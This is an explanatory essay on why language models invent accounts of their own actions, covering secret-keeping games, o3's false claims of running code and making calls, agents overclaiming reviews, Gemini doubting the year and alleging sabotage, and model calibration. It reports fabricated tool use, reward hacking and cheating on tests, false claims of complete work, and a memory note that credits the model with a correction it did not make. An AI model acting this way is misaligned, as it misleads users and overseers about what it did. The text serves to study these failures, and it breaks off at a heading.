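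Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that a better model would not solve the problem. If a model sees only the public conversation, its next reply comes from a distribution that depends on nothing else:

reply ~ π( · | visible history, new question)

Suppose two secret words both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The model's probabilities are the same whichever word it "chose" at the start, so its answer cannot reliably match that choice. It can stick to one word only by revealing enough in the visible conversation to identify it, which spoils the game.

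In a guessing game, a model that never picked a secret number can still look like a perfect host, as long as at least one possible number fits all its answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated this with Bulls and Cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. Guessers needed 5.92 guesses on average, whether the simulated host had picked a number or only kept its answers consistent. In the second case, the host's only false statement is its opening claim to have picked a number.

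### Why not admit that the record is gone?

Missing reasoning explains why o3 could not give a true account of where its number came from, but not why it gave a false one. It could easily and truthfully have written "I no longer have access to that." It also hardly needed its old reasoning to say whether it had run a program, because it had no means of running one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't write hidden chains of thought, so missing reasoning can't explain their false accounts.

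Defenders of the missing-information account can reply that the model has no indication that anything is missing, since nothing in the text marks where the software cut the reasoning out. According to the forum user, OpenAI also instructed these models not to describe their reasoning in visible messages, so they could not record it there for later use. o3's input was a conversation in which a competent assistant reported testing a number. The forum user suspected that a model in this position relies on its earlier messages, even when they look wrong, because they were written with information it now lacks.

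This would explain why o3 doubled down. If its earlier message was right about the test, something must have gone wrong afterwards, and the obvious explanation is a copying error. Trusting its own message in this way is the mistake that Ortega and colleagues illustrated with the prize and the frog.

But the reply works only if something also taught the model to treat its earlier claims as reliable and to fill in the story behind them. Either imitation or reinforcement learning could have done so.

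### Improvising a person or pleasing a grader

Soon after o3's release, Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025) collected complaints from users. One was looking for a place to get oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to confirm details about a café. Another asked about the chances of an alternate candidate for a Fulbright grant, and when the user asked for sources, o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations. Mowshowitz blamed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the scoring's designers did not intend. People who replied to the post disagreed about whether he was right.

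One commenter noted that o3 often said it had spent a weekend or an afternoon reading something when it had taken 36 seconds. No user would believe this, and o3 gained nothing if they did, since a user would rather have the answer in 36 seconds. But a person given the same task could have said it truthfully, so the commenter concluded that o3 was improvising like a base model, filling in a human character from very little information. The commenter conceded that the laptop and the phone calls were harder to explain this way, because the model might benefit if someone believed those claims.

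Another commenter added that telling a model it is a large language model gives it little guidance, because nobody had written about how one behaves before chat models existed. The model therefore falls back on how people behave, which includes spending weekends reading.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that o3 was behaving as expected of a model that had learned to exploit another model grading its work. Such a grader can't check whether a phone call took place, and may take a claim that one did as a sign of thorough research. The commenter's best evidence was that o3 sometimes cheated openly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had caught o3 exploiting flaws in its tests and leaving comments in its work such as "the cheating way". Mowshowitz quotes a user who reported a chain of thought in which o3 wrote that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy the user. OpenAI confirms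 in o3's system card, the safety report published with the model, that it trained the o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. That makes the theory plausible, but it doesn't show that any grader rewarded an invented phone call.

The weekend example is weaker evidence for improvisation than it first appears, because a claim that is useless with a real user may still have impressed a grader during training, and the model could have kept the habit. The reward theory can explain why o3 exaggerates its diligence, but the laptop, the clipboard and the weekend must have come from human writing. Most likely, o3 learned to tell such stories by imitating that writing, and reinforcement learning made it tell them more often.

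Nobody in the exchange could show how much each contributed. Transluce's comparison between models doesn't settle it, because OpenAI's reasoning models differ from its GPT models in two relevant ways. They had much more reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and they lost those chains between turns. False claims that make a model's work look worse, such as saying it skipped a step when it hadn't, would be more informative. Improvisation should produce some of these, while a model trying to impress a grader should avoid them.

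People also disagreed about whether to call this lying. The user's report of a planned fabrication is good evidence of a lie in that case. But one commenter objected that a model may know something in principle without using it at the time. For example, a model that has just written a small child's thoughts may agree, when asked, that they were too sophisticated. The same could be true of a model that falsely claims to have made a phone call and later admits that it can't make one.

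### With and without the earlier reasoning

Transluce proposed an experiment to test the missing-information account. Researchers would ask a model the same questions with and without its earlier chains of thought in the context. If missing reasoning is the main cause, most of the invented accounts should disappear when the reasoning is included. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for models' accounts of their past actions, but several studies from 2026 come close.

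Baldelli and colleagues had four open models host Hangman, and also play a patient with a hidden illness whom a medical student questions. After four turns they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they told the model to reveal its secret. In the others they asked whether the secret was this or that candidate, using five candidates that all fitted the answers so far, including the one it had revealed. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and no other. They ran 50 games in each condition, and these are the pass rates with earlier reasoning discarded or kept:

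| Model | Hangman, discarded | Hangman, kept | Illness, discarded | Illness, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

The missing reasoning accounts for nearly all of the failure in Hangman but less of it in the illness game, where Qwen3 32B barely improved with its reasoning restored.

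The models also failed in different ways. Without its reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, while the larger GPT-OSS model often confirmed several words in Hangman. Both had lost the same information, so the loss alone cannot determine whether a model makes something up. A test of honesty could easily misclassify such answers. *Lying to Win* (2026), for example, uses branching games of twenty questions to look for deception. A host that denies every object in such a game might be hiding its choice or might never have had one.

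In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) removed eight open models' earlier reasoning while the models worked through tasks with software tools, but kept the record of the models' actions and the results. Baichuan-M2-32B's success rate fell from 51.8% to 0.5%, while the rates of the three Qwen3 models changed by about three points or less. R1-Distill-14B improved, but only from 0.9% to 4.9%.

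Li and colleagues measured whether the models finished their tasks, not whether they gave false accounts, but they also examined some of the failures. When R1-Distill-14B lost only the first part of its reasoning, it issued the same command to list files 418 times in one session. Baichuan made a single call in one task and then stopped responding. Li and colleagues compare such failures to disorientation. A model that loops or stops has not invented an explanation to hide its confusion, but these tasks rarely call for an explanation, whereas the user with the prime number asked for one.

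A model can also give a false account when it still has its reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They planted a sentence in the model's chain of thought telling it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The sentence gave either a mild reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, or an extreme one, that he was human and the model hated humans. The obvious choice appeared in over 99% of lists without a planted sentence and in 7% to 44% of lists with one, depending on the model and the reason.

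Hao and colleagues then asked each model why it had left Einstein out. When the planted reason was mild, Qwen3-235B gave it 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and the small Qwen3-8B 14%. When it was extreme, the rates were 18%, 5% and 1%. Many of the other replies offered new reasons, such as a wish to include a variety of fields.

Qwen3-235B could hardly have reproduced the mild reason so often if its earlier reasoning had been missing. Its much lower rate for the extreme reason suggests that it was avoiding an embarrassing admission, which has little to do with memory. The figures probably overstate how often models invent reasons, though. Hao and colleagues asked the question after every planted sentence, even when the model had ignored the sentence and listed Einstein anyway, as DeepSeek-R1 did most often. They also counted a reply as an admission only if it restated the planted reason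 and accepted it as the model's own.

These experiments suggest that restoring the reasoning would reduce invented accounts but not eliminate them. Some newer systems keep it. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that OpenAI lets developers feed earlier reasoning back to its models, and that newer Claude models keep theirs by default while older ones did not. Li and colleagues list Anthropic as removing reasoning from old turns, but their single entry for the company does not separate older models from newer ones. DeepSeek advises developers to discard earlier reasoning. So whether a model has access to its earlier reasoning depends on the product and its settings, and most users have no easy way to find out.

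### What newer models claim about their own work

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5). All three pretended to have a word and answered when asked whether it contained an A. Gemini's reasoning summary shows that it first chose "GALAXY". On the next turn it answered that there was no A, because it had switched to "JUNGLE".

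When the researchers asked whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation, every model admitted that it was not. GPT-5.1 described its claim to be thinking of a word as role-play. The researchers had practically dictated this kind of admission, which o3 failed to make, by telling the models to be completely honest and to admit that they had no word if they couldn't see one. These answers don't show that a model would admit this without being pressed.

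A year later, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT's voice mode, in Turkish. ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number each time, but in every game, between the fourth and seventh turns, its answers stopped fitting any possible number. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed it, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were in the right place.

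At the end, the player gave up and asked for the number. In four games, ChatGPT named a number that contradicted most of its earlier answers. In the fifth, it said that it had forgotten, as an amnesic patient might. Kocakir and Ugurdag rightly consider this more honest than inventing a number, but it is still a false account if ChatGPT never had a number to forget. Five games on one ChatGPT account are a small sample, and OpenAI doesn't document whether voice mode keeps reasoning between turns.

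An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can also invent an action because of the program that runs it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found rates of fabricated tool use from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. The study examined 469 runs in which commercial models made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote out an action and then a final answer in the same reply. The program accepted the answer and ended the run before the action took place, so the answer relied on the model's guess at the tool's result.

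This fits the imitation argument well, because in a text about a completed search the result follows the request. But the program was partly responsible, because it should have stopped the model after the request and run the tool. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B a different interface, the share of runs with a real tool call rose from 61% to 93.5%. Something similar might have happened to o3 if it usually had a code tool and Transluce tested it without one.

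A model may also call the tool correctly and get nothing usable back. It can then make up the value or report the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that existing tests don't distinguish between these two responses, because neither gives the user what they asked for.

The strongest evidence that models can invent accounts even when they aren't missing information comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review collections of files for tasks such as checking a billing service for security flaws. They asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, and did not pressure it to hide anything. The files fitted into every model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

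Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They claimed to have reviewed everything in 53% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in only 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

In some of these runs the main agent may have lacked the information, because it had delegated part of the work to helper agents and could see only what they reported back. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated work in 61 of its 100 runs. Claude Opus 5 is a clearer case because it apparently doesn't use helpers unless asked. It had a record of which files it had opened. In the 61 runs where it left files unread, it admitted the gap in 25 and contradicted that record in the other 36 by claiming a complete review.

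## Why did Gemini models explain away the date instead of accepting that time had passed?

The day before Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade the model that the year was 2025, but Gemini insisted that it was 2024. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy showed it news articles and pictures from 2025, and Gemini accused him of making them with generative AI. It listed the "dead giveaways" that supposedly exposed real Wikipedia entries as fakes. Karpathy then noticed that the model's Google Search tool was off and turned it on. After one search, Gemini wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for gaslighting him.

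Many chatbots get the date wrong. Futurism reported that in early 2026 ChatGPT said 2027 was not next year, then corrected itself in the same reply. Gemini instead defended its mistake by inventing a man who forges encyclopedia articles.

Gemini 2.5 had already done much the same. In *Time craziness from the past*, a March 2025 post on Google's developer forum, a user describes sending it a link to a website that shows the current date. Gemini said it could open the page and that the page showed May 2024. It called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". In another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user played along with the model's belief about the year and eventually convinced it that they came from the future.

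The mistake can also disrupt ordinary work. In January 2026, raoul complained in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* that Gemini treated a 2026 date in a log as a software bug and kept trying to fix it.

In the blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, jefftk (2026) examined the summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning that Google shows to users. When jefftk asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini gave the right name, but its reasoning summary included this comment on the news reports it had found: "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." When jefftk asked about a talk show that the vice president had hosted, the summary described the search results as simulated and the exchange as a test of the model. The prompt gave the current time as 12 February 2026, and the summary presented even that as evidence of a test. The final answers were nearly always reasonable,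 and in these cases the invented account appeared only in the reasoning, which most users would never see.

### What a model should expect

A model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, which Tabbit reproduces, give the cutoff as January 2025. Google released the first Gemini 3 model about ten months later. If people use such a model evenly over the following year, the average conversation takes place 16 months after the cutoff, and none takes place in 2024. Without any other clue, the model's best estimate of the date would be around May 2026, and it should allow for events that its training text doesn't cover.

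Gemini could have honestly told Karpathy that its training text seemed to end around 2024, that it had no way to check today's date, and that his articles were probably real because people always use a model some time after its training. Its apology came close, mentioning that its training data ended in 2024. But Gemini made up the "internal clock". A reply on the developer forum points out that language models don't have one.

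Gemini's accusations look less strange if one grants it the false premise. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the year is later than 2024, after seeing some evidence:

P(later | evidence) / P(2024 | evidence) = [P(later) / P(2024)] × [P(evidence | later) / P(evidence | 2024)]

The error is in how certain the model is, before it sees any evidence, that the year is still 2024. Suppose a stack of articles from 2025 is 1,000 times as likely to turn up if the year is 2025 as if someone is playing a prank. A model that starts with a one-in-a-million belief in a later year ends up with odds of about 1 to 1,000 in favor of it, so it should still suspect a prank. A model that starts at 99% ends up with odds of 99,000 to 1 and has nothing to explain. A model that is practically certain it is 2024 has to explain away every piece of evidence against that date, and better evidence requires a more elaborate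 story. Some theories of confabulation in brain-damaged patients also trace it to a mistaken sense of the present.

Gemini's assumption that it was 2024 even helps to explain what it reported about the website. If it were May 2024, the page would show that date, and that is the date Gemini reported.

### Sabotage in the AI Village

In the AI Village, a public experiment, models from several companies get their own computers, a shared chat and goals to pursue for weeks at a time. Staff and enthusiasts who watch it have often seen Gemini 2.5 Pro blame its surroundings for its own mistakes. Their reports are anecdotes, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

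Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, describe a week in which Gemini 2.5 Pro led the other agents in documenting 26 bugs. Another time, it tried to click a chat icon that did not exist and a calculator opened, which became the "chat-to-calculator bug". When the Village's director explained that the agents' problems were mainly user error, Gemini recorded in its memory that all the failures it had catalogued came from its own mistakes. At a later chess tournament, it again reported "game-breaking bugs".

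Gemini 3 Pro handled a similar correction differently. It asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer could not. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its memory that it had debunked the bugs itself by careful testing, and left out the director's intervention.

By 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was blaming a "hostile, intelligent adversary". AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes its "Hostile Environment Manifesto", where it claimed "irrefutable proof" that the adversary existed. Staff asked the other agents to help, and they talked Gemini out of dismantling its firewall. Nine minutes after they started, it concluded that everything worked. A week later the correction was still in its memory, but it was no better at its tasks. It now blamed bugs for everything, though the staff say it mostly misclicks.

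According to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote and that may contain errors, Gemini retracted its sabotage theory after its own tests disproved it, but the retraction didn't last. The profile also says that in November 2026 Gemini twice panicked that all its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread the output of a command. Some of its complaints were justified, because it did have trouble with its browser and with entering text.

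As in the date cases, Gemini assumes it is working properly and looks for the fault elsewhere. In the Village, its notes probably make this worse, since it reads its old complaints as a record of what happened. The corrections removed particular claims, but Gemini soon made new ones of the same kind. These anecdotes aren't enough to conclude that Gemini models have a suspicious character and that the date is one symptom of it. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate model rewrites the reasoning that observers see, in which case some of the drama may not be Gemini's. The same doubt applies to the wording of jefftk's summaries.

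### How a model gets its idea of the present

The imitation argument explains well why a model would call 2026 fiction. The people who wrote its training text nearly always knew what year it was, so the text contains hardly any examples of a writer whose knowledge stopped 16 months ago. And if the text ends in January 2025, everything in it about 2026 is a forecast, a plan, a story or a mistake. A model that calls a 2026 news report satire, a simulation or a typing error is using one of the categories in its training text.

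van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. In the first, they gave it a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the next word. "Was" or "were" implies that the year is past, while "is", "are" or "will" implies that it isn't. They took the first year for which the second group of words became more probable than the first as the model's implied current year. Across 13 base models, this was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. In the second, they simply asked for the current year, using ten different prompts.

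When asked directly what year it was, base models gave no consistent answer. OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave 2011 on average, with a spread of 15 years between prompts, although its training text ran to December 2023. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 whatever the prompt, and the probability it gave to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%. Van Adrichem and colleagues then added 200 to every number from 1000 to 9999 in the fine-tuning data and trained the model again. The model then said the year was 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

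Pretraining gives a model a rough sense of the present, but in these models fine-tuning produced a definite year and the confidence to state it. This makes it harder to correct the date with an instruction. One version of OLMo2-1B was trained with the current year in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 351 years there, from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year for 94.6% of them, but used verb tenses that matched the year for only 1.7%.

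A model like this can say the year is 2026 while otherwise writing about 2026 as the future. Gemini's answers to jefftk look rather like that, because the replies were correct but the reasoning behind them was about a hypothetical world, though nobody has tested the connection. This also can't be the whole explanation, because every model has a training cutoff and not every model accuses people of forgery.

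### Ten thousand prompts and four sets of replies

An experiment on Gemini gives the best evidence about what else is needed. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal update that Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted on 14 June 2026, examines why removing bad examples from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often fails to remove a bad habit. The team's previous post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, had compared finished Gemini models with versions that had gone through pretraining and SFT but not reinforcement learning. The two behaved much alike on a range of safety tests, so SFT was the obvious place to look for the source of such habits.

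The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a newer model from the Allen Institute, and collected four sets of replies to them. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written the first set, which was used to train Olmo 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other two. The team then fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately, so that only the replies differed.

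To test for date confusion, the team gave each resulting model 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents from 2026. Another model read the reasoning and summaries and counted how often Gemini expressed doubt that it was 2026.

The doubt persisted in the model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies but not in the other three, and it was weaker than in Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's replies at random, the doubt rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

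The next step was to find out which replies mattered. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, either Gemini's reply or Olmo's mentioned a date. The team treated these separately from the other 9,266:

| Replies to the 734 date prompts | Replies to the other prompts | Did the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Yes, almost as much as before |

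The last row is surprising. Dropping Gemini's replies to the date prompts barely reduced the doubt, even though those replies are enough to produce it by themselves. Replacing them with Olmo's replies got rid of it.

Even if every example that mentions a date is removed, a model trained on the rest of Gemini's writing can still correctly guess how Gemini would treat an odd date, because the remaining examples have the same suspicious style. If the removed examples are replaced with ones from another source, the model can learn directly from those how to respond to a date.

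It is unclear what the model picks up from the remaining replies. Some may contain traces of doubt too mild for the filter to catch. Or Gemini's general manner may suggest an assistant that doubts dates, which would fit the persona theory of Marks and colleagues. Google DeepMind regards the smooth effect of random mixing as mild evidence for the persona theory, but cannot tell the two explanations apart. The team also tried swapping replies that refused a request, played a role or mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. None of these swaps changed the date doubt more than expected. The simulation result is odd, because simulations come up often in jefftk's summaries.

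The experiment does weaken two other explanations. One is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text by another model that started from the same weights, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. The other is that a single underlying "Gemini-ness" produces all the family's odd habits. The team also measured how much distress Gemini expressed after users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and this depended on the prompts in the fine-tuning data and hardly at all on which model had written the replies. If distress and date doubt have different causes, the sabotage stories in the AI Village may have another cause still.

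### Whose writing did the model imitate?

These results support the imitation argument in one respect, because Gemini 3 Flash picked up a habit of doubting the date from imitation training alone, without being rewarded for it.

The four runs also show that imitating confident human text is not enough to cause this behavior. In every run, the base model had read the same human text, with the same cutoff, and learned to answer as a fluent assistant. Only one run left it arguing about the date, and in that run it had copied another model's writing.

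The simpler argument could still hold if the base model doubts 2026 by default, and the replies from Olmo, Kimi and GLM trained this out while Gemini's did not. Most of the table fits that explanation too. Training on Olmo's replies without the date prompts could distinguish between the two explanations, because the model would see no examples of how to treat a date. Google DeepMind ran this combination for most of its filters, and says that dropping the date prompts had almost no effect. If that description covers this run, the model accepted 2026 without such examples, so doubt is not simply its default.

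None of this explains how Gemini 3.1 Pro came to doubt dates. It may have learned the habit from its own fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind notes that once one model has a behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on to later models. Training a model to distrust strange claims, as a defence against manipulation, might also make it doubt dates. Some model still had to be the first to doubt a date, and the idea that 2026 is fiction most likely came from pretraining text in which 2026 was always fictional. Fine-tuning would then determine whether the assistant expresses that idea.

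The test also counts any doubt about the date, whatever explanation accompanies it. A summary that calls the year a probable typing error scores the same as one that alleges an elaborate hoax. The test is therefore better evidence about why Gemini rejects the date than about why it accused Karpathy of faking Wikipedia.

### Is it only Gemini?

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post questioned whether the trait is specific to Google's models. The commenter had quickly tested Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, against two of Google's open Gemma models. The Gemma models expressed disbelief about the date, "but not much more than Qwen". The commenter gave no figures and asked for the 800 prompts to test this properly.

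If the commenter is right, a cause that all these companies share, such as the training cutoff, deserves more weight. The fine-tuning result would still hold, because it compares replies on a single base model. QwQ-32B, an older Qwen model, wrote some of Olmo's replies, but Olmo didn't pick up disbelief from them. This suggests that either the habit appeared only in newer Qwen models, or it doesn't spread through replies like these.

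The figures from van Adrichem and colleagues seem at first to point the other way. When the system prompt named a year, Qwen3.5-27B gave that year for all 351 target years, while Gemma3-27B did so for only 30% of them. But the smaller Gemma3-12B did so for 99%, so this isn't a simple difference between two model families. Repeating a year from the system prompt is also easier than accepting the date in a newspaper, and a model has good reason to reject the claim that it is 1900.

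### Telling the model what year it is

Most of the proposed remedies don't change the model. Karpathy's was a search engine. Someone replying to raoul called the problem a known issue and recommended putting the date in the prompt. Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash include the line "Remember it is 2026 this year", and an earlier version had 2025. Putting the date in the prompt can work, but jefftk's prompt also contained it, and Gemini took it as a sign that it was being tested.

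The experiment suggests replacing Gemini's replies about dates in the fine-tuning data instead of deleting them. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the experiment among the Google DeepMind safety team's studies of training but doesn't mention a fix for date confusion.

Another possible method comes from the next post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents saying that Gemini has certain traits, and then on invented chats in which it shows them. The chats were effective, and the traits carried over to situations unlike those in the training data. The same kind of document could explain that people always use a model some time after its training text ends. Judging by the 734 date prompts, a few hundred chats in which Gemini accepts a newspaper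 from 2026 as real might be enough.

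## How closely does a model's confidence match what it knows?

When Gemini's replies repeatedly gave the year as 2024, they showed no doubt. The model may have assigned almost no probability to any other year, or it may have assigned a fair probability to 2025 that its wording didn't reflect. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure a model's confidence and compare it with how often the model is right.

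A model is calibrated if the two agree, so that 70% of the answers it holds with 70% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the number of answers altogether.

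### Nine conjectures out of 87

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model gave each one a probability of success, then worked on them until the start of September. The researchers dropped 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model solved nine of the other 87, all with computer-checked proofs.

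| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–100% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

The weighted average of the gaps is:

(42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87 = 51.3 points

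So the ECE is 0.513, which is very bad. By its own figures the model should have solved about 54 of the problems.

The model's confidence scores still ranked the problems fairly well, though they were very poor estimates of its chance of solving them. It solved three of the eight problems to which it gave a percentage chance of success in the eighties, but only two of the 42 in the lowest confidence bin. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.714. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

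Some of the overconfidence may come from the request, which required 100 conjectures with at least a 50% chance of success. The model had to give 100 estimates of 50% or more, whatever it could solve, and nearly half of them were only just above that minimum. It was also forecasting future work, which is harder to judge than an answer it has already written.

A low ECE doesn't prove that a model knows the answers either, because a model that guesses at random is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained only to reduce calibration error. That error fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

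### Probabilities, repeated answers and words

Researchers can get a confidence score from a model by reading the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer, by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, or by asking the model how sure it is.

Measuring a model's confidence by the probability of a particular wording can give a different result from counting how often it repeats an answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording may have a low probability even if the model never names another city. Counting repeated answers avoids this problem, as long as answers with the same meaning are counted together.

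With the invented birthdays, the token probabilities and the repeated answers both show that the model is guessing. Only its words don't.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number doesn't necessarily help, because the model generates that number as text too. The number may reflect how people talk about being sure, as suggested by the study that traced OLMo's stated confidence to its training documents. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that a stated probability may partly reflect the prompt's instructions or framing instead of the model's underlying uncertainty.

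### What base models had and later training damaged

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters and measured the probability the models assigned to each answer letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on a test built around common misconceptions.

However, accuracy and calibration both dropped when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". The largest model avoided that option even after seeing 20 worked examples. It could compare four specific answers, but it was bad at rejecting every answer it was given, which is closer to what a model needs to do when it is lost.

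Kadavath and colleagues had models answer questions, then showed them their answers and measured the probability they assigned to each being true. Without examples in the prompt, this probability tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With examples, it became fairly reliable, and on short questions it improved further when the prompt also included several of the model's own attempts.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. The model was well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other kinds of task it could still partly separate what it knew from what it didn't, but its probabilities were often far too low. The predicted probability also rose, as it should, when the prompt contained a document with the answer.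 At least a little of the signal seems to be about the model itself and not just the difficulty of the question, because when the researchers compared two models of similar ability, each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

A chat model did worse in a quick test. Its calibration looked very poor after reinforcement learning from human ratings, but the researchers largely repaired it on three tests by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, to 2.5. At that setting, a split of 90% to 10% between two options becomes about 71% to 29%. Raising the temperature doesn't change the order in which the model ranks the options, so the repair worked only because the ranking was still sound. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which similarly show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions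 after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Pretraining only scores the next token, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it also corrects probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the meaning of whole answers. If a model's most common answers make up 70% of its samples but are right only 60% of the time, pretraining should lower their probability, as long as the adjustment is easy to learn.

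The model can only make this adjustment if it has some indication, before it writes the first word, of how its answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. Models for which the add-on learned this easily were also better calibrated.

Researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, usually drawing 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did as well as the large ones. Many chat models were overconfident. The researchers made a cleaner comparison with three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour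 replies that a judge preferred. Calibration stayed fairly good after fine-tuning but became much worse after preference training.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation, and neither seems to do much harm to how well the spread of a model's answers reflects what it knows. But imitation doesn't teach the model to report that spread in words. Preference training then makes the spread less reliable. This comparison rests on one small model family, but it agrees with the older results from Anthropic and OpenAI.

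Adjusting the temperature to flatten a model's probabilities doesn't always improve calibration as much as it did for Kadavath and colleagues. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, this method reduced a preference-trained model's expected calibration error only from 0.195 to 0.113, whereas further fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024.

Reasoning before answering also worsens calibration. On school maths problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident: their most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up a smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. Before working through a problem, a model often can't predict its final answer, so the mechanism that Nakkiran and colleagues propose fails. Many current models reason this way, so disagreement between their samples is a less direct sign of ignorance.

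### What current models state

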